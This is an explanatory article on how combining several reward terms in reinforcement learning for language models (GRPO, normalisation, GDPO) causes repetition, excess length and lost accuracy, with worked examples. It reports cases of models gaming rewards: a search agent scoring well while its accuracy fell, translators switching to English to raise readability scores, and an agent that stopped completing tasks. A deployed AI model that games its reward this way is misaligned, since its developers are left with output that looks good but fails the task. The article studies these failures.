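# Repetition and excess length caused by combining several rewards in language model training

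## How a language model is trained on several rewards at once

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. In this stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

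One score rarely covers everything a developer wants. An answer to a mathematics problem, for example, should be correct, follow a fixed format, stay within a reasonable length and read well. Developers therefore score each of these separately and add the scores together. The total can rise without the answers improving, and two common symptoms are repetition and text that continues long after answering the question.

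### Sampling and scoring answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, published in May 2025, describes the basic training loop. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using several reward signals, and updates the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Sampling means drawing answers according to those probabilities, so one prompt yields several different answers, called a group. An update then raises the probabilities of some sampled answers and lowers those of others, and the probabilities of similar answers shift with them. A reward can strengthen a habit such as padding only if it sometimes appears in the samples.

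The scores come mainly from fixed rules and reward models. A fixed rule is a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a reference solution, or check that the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags, and return 1 or 0. A reward model is a model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and influential example, people compared two summaries of the same Reddit post and chose the better one. The reward model gave each summary a number and was trained to give the preferred summary the higher one. The loss for each pair was −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Developers can also prompt an existing language model to grade answers, in which case it is usually called a judge.

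### The composite reward

The training software needs one number per answer. The usual way to get it is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the reward terms, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and R is the composite reward. The task reward scores what the designer mainly wants, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Every other term is auxiliary. Typical pairings in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) are a correctness check with a score for format, length or style, and unit tests with a bonus for fast code. The paper describes how the terms are combined as an engineering decision that teams tune for each project.

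Developers often do little tuning when they combine rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach as adding up all the rewards and giving the total to the training algorithm. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for widely used training software, states that every reward function has a weight of 1.0 unless the user sets another. Even with equal weights, a reward that ranges from 0 to 10 can change the total ten times as much as one that ranges from 0 to 1.

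A small composite reward looks like the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses two rule-based terms, one for accuracy and one for format. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) adds up four:

- a length score that rises with the number of words and stops rising at 50
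- the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words
- a bonus of 0.3 if the text contains punctuation
- a deduction of 0.3 if the text has fewer than five words

The first two rewards conflict because longer texts reuse more words. All four depend only on the answer's text and none measures medical accuracy, so a false explanation can receive the same reward as a true one.

### From reward to advantage

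Training uses the advantage rather than R itself, where the advantage is how much better or worse an answer scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

Most of the experiments on composite rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes its baseline from the group itself. For answer i,

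Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the only reward is correctness, and two answers in a group of four are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

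Two properties of this formula matter for repetition and length. First, it scores each answer only relative to the others in its group, so if four bad answers have different scores, the highest-scoring one still gets a positive advantage. Second, when the reward comes only at the end of an answer, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in the answer the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless paragraph, training therefore reinforces that paragraph along with the step that solved the problem. This effect should average out over many groups if answers without the paragraph score at least as well, but not if an auxiliary reward term raises the score of answers that contain it.

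Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, the R1-Zero recipe samples 16, and the default in the Hugging Face software is 8. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the quality of the advantage estimate depends on the group size, how much the rewards differ, and which version of the standard deviation the software computes.

### PPO and the KL penalty

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second network, called the value model, to predict the reward. It computes the advantage from the difference between this prediction and the outcome. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a main reason for replacing it with the group mean. Both methods use the composite reward at the same point, but GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the spread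 of the group's rewards.

PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) does this by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probability, so that pushing the ratio further outside a narrow band around 1 no longer increases the objective. GRPO clips the ratio in the same way.

Clipping restrains each step but not the total distance over thousands of steps. For that, developers add a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the underlying measure of difference between two probability distributions). They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. In the summarization work the full reward was

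R = r − β · log(policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of the answer)

In this form the penalty is one more term in the sum, with β as its weight. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's total reward by 2.3β. The penalty is zero when both models are equally likely to write the answer.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, keeps them in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and, in tasks where people judged only style, keeps the text coherent and on topic. The summarization experiments show why the second purpose matters. They compared policies trained with different values of β by having people judge their summaries against reference summaries. A little optimization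 against the reward model improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and at the highest levels of optimization its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model was an early version and the only term besides the penalty, so this problem can arise even without several rewards.

GRPO moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty still competes with the other terms, but dividing by the group's standard deviation no longer rescales it. Its weight, β, has shrunk over the years, from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in the R1-Zero recipe. Hugging Face now sets it to zero by default because several studies found that GRPO trains well without it. The same defaults make one update per batch of samples, so the clip has no effect either,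 and only the composite reward guides the policy.

### What counts as repetition and excess length

Repetition within an answer means that the same text, or the same statement in other words, appears again without adding anything. Verbatim repetition is easy to count. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) defines a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. On problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses when it always chose the most probable next token.

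That test misses restatement. In one of their examples, the model first derived the same simple fact about a word puzzle repeatedly in different words, and only later began repeating a single sentence endlessly. This order seems to be typical. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped the sentences of looping answers by the model's internal representation of them and found that the meaning began to repeat before the wording did. They also distinguish loops of statements from loops of digits, which appear in long calculations. Qwen3-8B-base, a model without any such reward training, produced digit loops in about a fifth of its answers to a set of problems designed to provoke loops, so a loop alone is not evidence of a badly designed reward.

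Repetition can also occur across answers, when the same word, phrase or sentence pattern appears in many replies to unrelated prompts more often than in some baseline. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Checking answers one at a time would not flag this, because each answer may look normal. The baseline can be an earlier model, as here, or human writing, which *Antislop* (2025) uses to find the patterns that a given model overuses.

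An answer has excess length when it uses more tokens than it needs to reach the same quality. Growth in excess length during training is called length inflation, which *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes as longer output without a proportional gain in quality. The extreme case is truncation. Every training run sets a maximum length (1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath*, 32,768 in the R1-Zero recipe), and the software cuts off any answer that reaches it, often before the model has stated a result.

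The definition refers to need because hard problems can take long reasoning, and cutting it can reduce accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with training under a cap of about 4,000 tokens. The cap lowered the score from 87.2 to 86.5 on the MATH500 mathematics problems and from 41.0 to 32.5 on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar case in which at least some of the extra length turned out to be useful. The model's reasoning had become much longer after reinforcement learning, and the team wondered whether the model was exploiting the reward. They added a penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero by 16,000. The median length fell to about 4,000 tokens, but accuracy on their benchmark dropped from 24.6% to 20.9%, below the 22.8% that the model had scored before any reinforcement learning. Some of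 the extra text may still have been padding, but the penalty was based only on length, so it could not separate padding from useful reasoning.

### Four answers to one question

In an invented example, the policy writes four answers to the same question. Answer A is correct and short, B is correct and long, C is wrong and short, and D is wrong, long and repetitive. A rule gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A style judge also scores each answer, and it gives longer text higher scores. The composite reward is the sum of the two scores, each with a weight of 1.

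| Answer | Correctness | Style | Sum | Advantage from correctness alone | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1.21 |
| B: correct, long | 1 | 6 | 7 | +1 | +0.73 |
| C: wrong, short | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −0.73 |
| D: wrong, long, repetitive | 0 | 8 | 8 | −1 | +1.21 |

The mean of the four sums is 5.5, and the sums differ from it by −2.5, +1.5, −1.5 and +2.5. The squares of these differences average 4.25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 4.25, about 2.06. Dividing each difference by 2.06 gives the last column. The standard deviation is calculated as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which averages the squares over all the answers in the group. Software that divides the sum of the squares by one less than the group size would give ±1.05 and ±0.63, with the same signs and order.

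D ranks first and A last, so the update most strongly encourages the wrong, repetitive answer and most strongly discourages the short correct one. It discourages A more than C, even though C is wrong. Correctness is still worth one point in every sum, but the style scores span six points, so the sign of each advantage depends only on length, with positive advantages for both long answers and negative ones for both short answers.

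## Why a sum of rewards can rise while the answers get worse

In the example of four answers, the wrong answer D beat the correct answer A because it scored one point less for correctness but six more for style. This can happen with any plain sum, because each term adds its points whether or not the answer earned the others. Two answers with a total of 0.9 therefore receive the same advantage, even if one got its points for being correct and the other for format and style.

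A correct answer can receive a negative advantage, as A did, even when the auxiliary scores do not favor wrong answers. *GDEPO* (2026) derives this for auxiliary scores that are statistically independent of correctness. Such scores mostly add noise because they help right and wrong answers equally often. Over many groups, correct answers still receive higher advantages on average. The average update lowers accuracy only when the behavior that earns auxiliary points also makes correct answers less common.

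### Why the easy term improves first

Suppose a model solves 2% of its problems and uses the required format in 50% of its answers. Correctness and format are worth one point each, and neither affects the other. In a group of eight answers, the chance that none is correct is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In those groups, correctness adds zero to every answer's reward, so format alone determines which answers training encourages. But more than 99% of groups contain both answers that use the required format and answers that don't.

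If p is the share of answers that pass a test, the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 score is √(p(1−p)). *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses this formula to explain that a model learns little from problems it nearly always solves because the update shrinks with the standard deviation. The formula is symmetric, so the same holds for problems the model almost never solves. When the format and correctness rewards are summed, GRPO divides both by the same number, and each reward's effect on the behavior it scores is proportional to its variance, p(1−p). The variance is 0.25 for format and 0.0196 for correctness, so the effect is about 13 times as strong for format.

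The difference adds up over a training run. If the log-odds of each behavior is a separate parameter of the model, the same formula implies that correctness rises only from 2% to 3.8% while format rises from 50% to 95%. The average total reward rises from 0.52 to 0.99, and 96% of that gain comes from format.

Correctness can still improve later in this example, because once nearly every answer has the right format, only correctness distinguishes one answer from another. But accuracy can fall if raising one reward lowers the other. Suppose a slow method of answering is correct 10% of the time and earns 0.3 auxiliary points on average, while a quick method is correct 4% of the time and earns 0.9. The totals are 0.40 and 0.94, so training moves the model toward the quick method and its accuracy drops by more than half. The weight on correctness would have to exceed 10 for the slow method to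 score higher.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case, a graph search task that the starting model never solved. With no correct answers to reinforce, learning stalled. Methods that used denser rewards, incentives for variety or finer assignment of credit didn't help, but adding easier problems to the training data did, with no change to the algorithm. In this situation, an auxiliary reward that is easy to earn keeps changing the model, but not toward correct answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a common complaint on developer forums, in which users see a format reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero and ask whether the software has a bug.

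### A length limit learned within 100 steps

Liu and colleagues saw the easier reward, for length, improve first when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then partly recovered, but with ordinary GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. The early drop also occurred with their own method, which normalizes each reward separately, so how GRPO computes advantages does not fully explain it.

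As with the cap of about 4,000 tokens that Li, Lou and colleagues tested, the cost showed up mainly on the hardest problems:

| Model | AIME accuracy before | AIME accuracy after GRPO | AMC accuracy before | AMC accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 62.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 85.2% |

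All three models lost accuracy on AIME and gained slightly on AMC, an easier contest. The share of the smallest model's AIME answers that exceeded 4,000 tokens fell from 91.5% before training to 10.8% after. The model therefore did not already satisfy the length term, but it could do so with a simple change of behavior, and no such change makes a model better at contest mathematics.

Here the exchange of one term for another made some answers too short, not too long.

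### A search agent trained on five terms

Verma gives a detailed account of a run in which the exchange went further. It is one author's report of his own experiments, which he ran on small budgets. The model was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and it could search Wikipedia several times before answering a question. Its composite reward had five terms:

- correctness, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the words of the final answer and those of the reference answer
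- grounding, a bonus for answer words that appear in the retrieved passages
- cost, a deduction for the number of searches and turns
- redundancy, a deduction for search queries that resemble earlier ones
- action validity, a deduction for malformed search commands

Correctness had a weight of 1.00, and the other four terms counted in full even when the answer was wrong. Verma measured progress separately by exact match, the share of held-out questions on which the model's final answer matches the reference.

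| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | What else he recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | grounding improving, number of searches under control |
| 1000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one search |
| 1302 | collapse | bad | answer length and truncation shot up |
| 1416 | second collapse | bad | he had doubled the maximum length |

By step 1000 the training score looked good, but exact match had fallen by about seven points. Verma concludes that the model was earning reward for behaving like a good search agent without doing the harder task of finding the answer.

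His text describes that behavior as searching a lot, but his table shows about one search at step 1000. The deductions favor a single search, which keeps the search penalty low and leaves no earlier query to duplicate. An answer copied from the retrieved passage can then earn the grounding bonus even if it is wrong. But many of the test questions need facts from two or more pages. In a separate experiment, raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on such questions by about 15 points, so stopping after one search would plausibly cause much of the loss in accuracy.

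The breakdown at step 1302 was different. Answers grew until the software cut them off. None of the five reward terms measured text length or repeated sentences (the redundancy deduction compared only search queries), so the reward did not directly discourage padding.

Verma infers that the structure of the reward caused the search agent's collapse, because the collapse returned at step 1416 even after he doubled the maximum length. The length limit was an obvious possible cause because it had mattered in an earlier arithmetic task. In that task, a limit of 256 tokens truncated every answer, which left nothing to score. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced truncation to about 3%, and the model learned the task.

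The second collapse is good evidence that the limit was not the main problem, but weaker evidence that the plain sum was. Verma later trained on a plain sum again, in a comparison with his preferred design, which counts the side terms only to the extent that the answer is correct. The plain-sum run declined and did worse than that design, but it did not collapse. A plain sum therefore does not always cause runaway length, and something else in the first run probably contributed.

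The size of the fall in exact match is also uncertain, though its direction fits the other evidence. Many early evaluations in this project used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points on one dataset. If these two averages came from six datasets of that size, each would have a margin of about six points.

### When extra terms helped

Verma also trained the search agent on correctness alone. When he rewarded only matches with the reference answer, accuracy rose and then leveled off around step 2000, below that of Search-R1, a published search agent with 3 billion parameters. Rewarding F1, which gives partial credit, made training more stable at first. But in a later comparison, the run with F1 alone collapsed, and he stopped it at about step 600. The model made many redundant searches that did not improve its answers. Runs with several reward terms,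 including the one that used a plain sum, did not collapse in the same comparison.

He offers two explanations. The first is that a single reward term stops providing a useful signal once the model has learned what it can from it, while several unrelated terms are unlikely to all stop being useful at the same time. The second is that F1 alone doesn't penalize searching. An extra search sometimes helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches tends to rise unless another term penalizes them.

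The second explanation accounts for the needless searches more directly, but his experiments do not show which term prevented the collapse. He tried to remove one term at a time, but the run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, he paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and he had not started the run without the redundancy term when he published.

The problem of a single inadequate reward appeared much earlier in text summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) rewarded a model for ROUGE, a score for the overlap between its summary and a human one. This raised the ROUGE-1 score on news articles from 38.30 with ordinary supervised training to 41.16, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. Many summaries ended in a string of fragments. When they rewarded ROUGE-2,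 which counts matching word pairs, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length. Mixing the ROUGE objective with supervised next-word prediction gave a ROUGE-1 score of 39.87 and the best readability, 7.04. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the supervised objective and added rewards for covering important content and for following logically from the source. This gave better results on several automatic measures than using ROUGE as the only reward. The objectives added in both papers measured qualities that ROUGE missed.

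A student project points the other way. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. He compared three composite rewards, with five runs of each:

| Terms | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy, format | 48.4% | 287 |
| accuracy, format, length, repetition | 22.8% | 412 |
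| accuracy, format, length, repetition, reasoning markers | 29.9% | 385 |

Three of the five runs with four reward terms collapsed. Pradipta reports that the model earned the length bonus by writing wordy answers with little content.

His formulas show how that could raise the total reward. The length term rose with length for right and wrong answers alike, up to a cap of 500. After weighting, a wrong answer could gain 0.08 by growing from almost nothing to the cap, while the repetition term could subtract at most 0.05. A long, wrong answer made entirely of repeated text therefore scored higher than a very short wrong one. A correct answer earned 0.8 for accuracy, but this affected the ranking only in groups that contained a correct answer. The untrained model solved slightly less than 22.8% of the problems, so with six answers per group, at least a fifth of groups would initially have had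 no correct answer. In those groups the smaller terms decided the ranking, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified the differences in reward.

The thesis is weak evidence. It covers one small model and one dataset, and it changed several reward terms and weights at once. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 5 × 10⁻⁵, at least 50 times the rates Verma recommends as a starting point. The two-term runs were stable at that rate, but a lower one might have kept some of the other runs stable too. The results also do not show that accuracy falls with each added term, since five terms did better than four.

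### What could reconcile these results

The pattern is better explained by what the model can do to earn each reward, and what it would do without that reward, than by the number of rewards.

A simple format term is usually harmless because the model can satisfy it without changing how it solves the problem. In the Groningen experiment, nearly all answers from all the trained models had the right format, and a term that every answer earns cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The length reward kept separating answers for much longer, and wrong answers could earn it too. In the search agent, the cost term discouraged useless searches, but in a plain sum it also rewarded stopping too soon.

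*PrAg-PO* (2026) supports the distinction for format rewards. In its mathematics experiments, simple format rewards added to the total often worked best, while more complicated rules could reduce accuracy. One rule, meant to stop the model from producing gibberish at the end, gave a reward only if the model wrote fewer than 70 characters after its final answer. This rule led to early collapse, which shows that an added reward can do harm even when it targets a real fault.

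The closest thing to a controlled test is *TIER* (2026), which trained a model to solve problems by calling several software tools in sequence. It kept the starting model, algorithm and sampling budget fixed and changed only the reward. Every version of the reward scored format and the correctness of the final answer. Adding a term for tool calls that ran without error lowered overall accuracy, because the model sent most questions to a few tools that reliably ran, whether or not they were the right ones. The full reward also checked whether each call had the proper structure for its tool, which made relying on those few tools less rewarding. It was the only version to keep accuracy at 90% or more for sequences of every length tested.

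## How normalisation changes the weight of each term

In the example of four answers, correctness and style each had a weight of 1, but style decided the outcome because its scores varied more. A term's influence depends on both the weight the designer gives it and how much its scores vary within the group.

### The variance of a weighted sum

For each term k, let σₖ be the standard deviation of its scores within the group, and let zₖ be an answer's score on that term, measured in standard deviations from the group mean. The answer's deviation from the mean is then σₖzₖ. GRPO adds up these deviations with their weights and divides the total by S, the standard deviation of the composite reward:

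A = (w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + … + wₙσₙzₙ) / S

The effective weight of term k is therefore wₖσₖ/S. Since S is the same for every term, doubling a term's spread σₖ shifts the balance between terms as much as doubling its weight wₖ.

S depends on how the terms vary together. Squaring the weighted sum of deviations and averaging over the group gives, for two terms,

S² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂Cov(r₁, r₂)

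Each pair of terms has its own covariance, which is the average product of the two terms' deviations from their means. It is positive when answers that do well on one term tend to do well on the other, which makes S larger and the advantages smaller. When two terms conflict, their covariance is negative and has the opposite effect.

In the example of four answers, correctness has a variance of 0.25 and style has a variance of 5. Their covariance is −0.5, because the style judge scored the wrong answers higher on average than the correct ones. S² is therefore 0.25 + 5 − 1 = 4.25, as before. The effective weights are 0.24 for correctness and 1.08 for style, so style counts about four and a half times as much.

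*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three reward terms. The first has a variance of 14.17, about 91% of the composite reward's variance of 15.55. The other two have a correlation of 0.98 with each other but vary much less. The published figures imply that the first term has nine times the standard deviation of either of the others, and so nine times the effective weight.

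*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same imbalance through the correlation between each term and the advantage. With all weights equal to 1, this correlation is the term's variance plus its covariances with the other terms, divided by σₖS. For the four answers, it is 0.98 for style and −0.24 for correctness, so an update on this group would slightly favor wrong answers.

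The spread of each reward differs between prompts and changes as the model learns, so the effective weights also change, even if the designer never edits the written weights.

### When every answer gets the same task reward

Dividing by S scales every term in a group by the same factor, so the balance between terms within the group stays the same. The balance between groups changes, because a group whose rewards differ by hundredths ends up with advantages as large as those of a group whose rewards differ by whole points.

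*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with two groups of three answers. One has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

This matters most when every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, so that only auxiliary terms distinguish them. If just one such term b, with weight w, varies, the advantage is

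A = w(b − mean of b) / (w × standard deviation of b) = (b − mean of b) / standard deviation of b

Normalisation cancels a term's weight when only that term varies within a group. In *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), for example, a model that answers questions about images receives a penalty for extra looks at the image. When all the answers in a group are right and only the number of unnecessary looks differs, a penalty weight of 0.05 produces the same update as one of 0.5.

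*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out that the weight generally does not cancel in mixed groups. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, and an auxiliary term with a weight of 0.01 gives one point to one answer of each kind. The two right answers then differ in advantage by only 0.02. If all four answers were right and the points stayed the same, the same difference in reward would become a difference in advantage of 2. A weight of 0.01 therefore keeps the term's influence small only in mixed groups.

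Such ties are common with hard problems, as in the earlier example of a model that solves 2% of its problems.

### The dark room experiment

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested how this scaling affects a whole training run. Language models learned to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and received a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. At each step, the models also predicted what they would observe next, and an auxiliary term added 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the term could contribute at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

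The term nevertheless dominated training. Eleven runs that kept this reward throughout and used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed, across three model sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. From training step 85 onward, the 4-billion-parameter model completed no tasks. It predicted its observations almost perfectly and used all 50 steps the simulation allowed. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimizes surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

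Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three led to collapse, with final success rates of 1% or less. The largest advantages in groups of failed attempts ranged from about 7 to 9 and did not consistently rise or fall with the coefficient. They could grow this large because the software pooled every step of every attempt in a group, up to about 200 values, before normalizing. As the model failed more often, more groups contained only failures, and the prediction reward determined more of the training.

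Changing one part of the setup at a time showed what the collapse required. These are results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Setup | Success rate near the end of training |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups with only failures left out | 39.6% |
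| Prediction reward, each term normalized separately | 31.2% |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4% |

The random reward did harm, but the model could not learn to earn it, and training did not collapse. Collapse therefore seems to require both a reward term that keeps varying and a behavior that reliably earns it. The division was also necessary for collapse, since leaving it out restored the original success rate.

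Most of these results come from a single run, and one evaluation could be off by almost nine points, so the small differences at the top of the table mean little. The drop from about 50% to 1% is much too large to be noise. The cancellation holds only while the auxiliary term accounts for most of the variation in the group. These runs also had a small penalty for invalid actions, so a coefficient far below 0.01 might have been harmless.

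### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This also helps when a reward model's scores are noisy, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus random error. When the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the variation is error, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it to the same scale as real differences in quality. Leaving out the division raised their 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was an exact check of right or wrong.

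This remedy keeps small differences small, but it does not change the balance between terms within a group. That balance depends only on wₖσₖ, so correcting it requires changing the weights or the spreads.

### Normalizing each term separately

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, puts every term on the same scale before adding them. They motivate this with an example in which two answers to one prompt can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the answers' totals differ, they are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO's normalisation turns each of these pairs into −0.71 and +0.71, so an answer that wins on both terms gets the same advantage as one that wins on a single term.

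GDPO computes the advantage in three steps:

1. For each term separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up for each answer.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch, which contains many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

After step 2, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41. Totals of 1 and 2 still give the same advantages as 0 and 1, because in both cases the answers differ on one term. Step 3 stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

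GDPO still loses some information. If three answers each total one point, two earning it on one term and the third on the other, GDPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can distinguish them. The advantages are zero because each answer's normalized scores on the two terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

### Results with tool calls and mathematics

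Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which the model has to choose a software function and fill in its arguments. The correctness term ranged from −3 to 3 and the format term was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
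| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest, but they appear in both models and on both measures. It is more surprising that training without the division completely failed to teach the format, since removing the division fixed Wang's agent. A likely reason is that ordinary GRPO scales up the format score in groups that tie on correctness, while without the division, format differences stay small next to correctness differences of up to six points. Scaling up a minor term therefore helps when it rewards something useful that the model would otherwise not learn.

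In mathematics, GDPO recovered part of the accuracy that the three models trained with a 4,000-token limit had lost on AIME under GRPO:

| Model | AIME before | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens, GRPO | Over 4,000 tokens, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

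GDPO was more accurate and exceeded the limit less often in all three cases, but no model regained its original accuracy. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO's advantage is therefore less consistent than the paper's summary states. In a programming experiment with a third term for code that runs without errors, the two methods solved about the same number of test cases, and GDPO's programs had slightly fewer bugs.

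### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues had proposed nearly the same method a few months earlier. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each term within the group and adds the results, without the batch step. If the K terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

Their translation experiments show clearly what a larger spread can do. The models translated English into Japanese and earned one score for accuracy, based on a comparison with a reference translation, and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. For Llama-3.2-3B the results were:

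| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The last column shows the evaluation by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Under GRPO, the translator first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It returned a simpler English sentence instead, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula.

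The same thing happened in Chinese, where 68.7% of the outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Leaving out the division did not help (70.7%), as the formula for the effective weight would suggest. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO. It also nearly closed the gap in the judge's preferences, which were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Normalisation thus reduced the damage from a faulty readability score, but correcting the score removed most of the problem.

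Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each term's mean and variance once, before training, and kept those values fixed. This prevented the problem in the Japanese task too, so a reasonable scale for each term was enough there, without recalculating it for every group.

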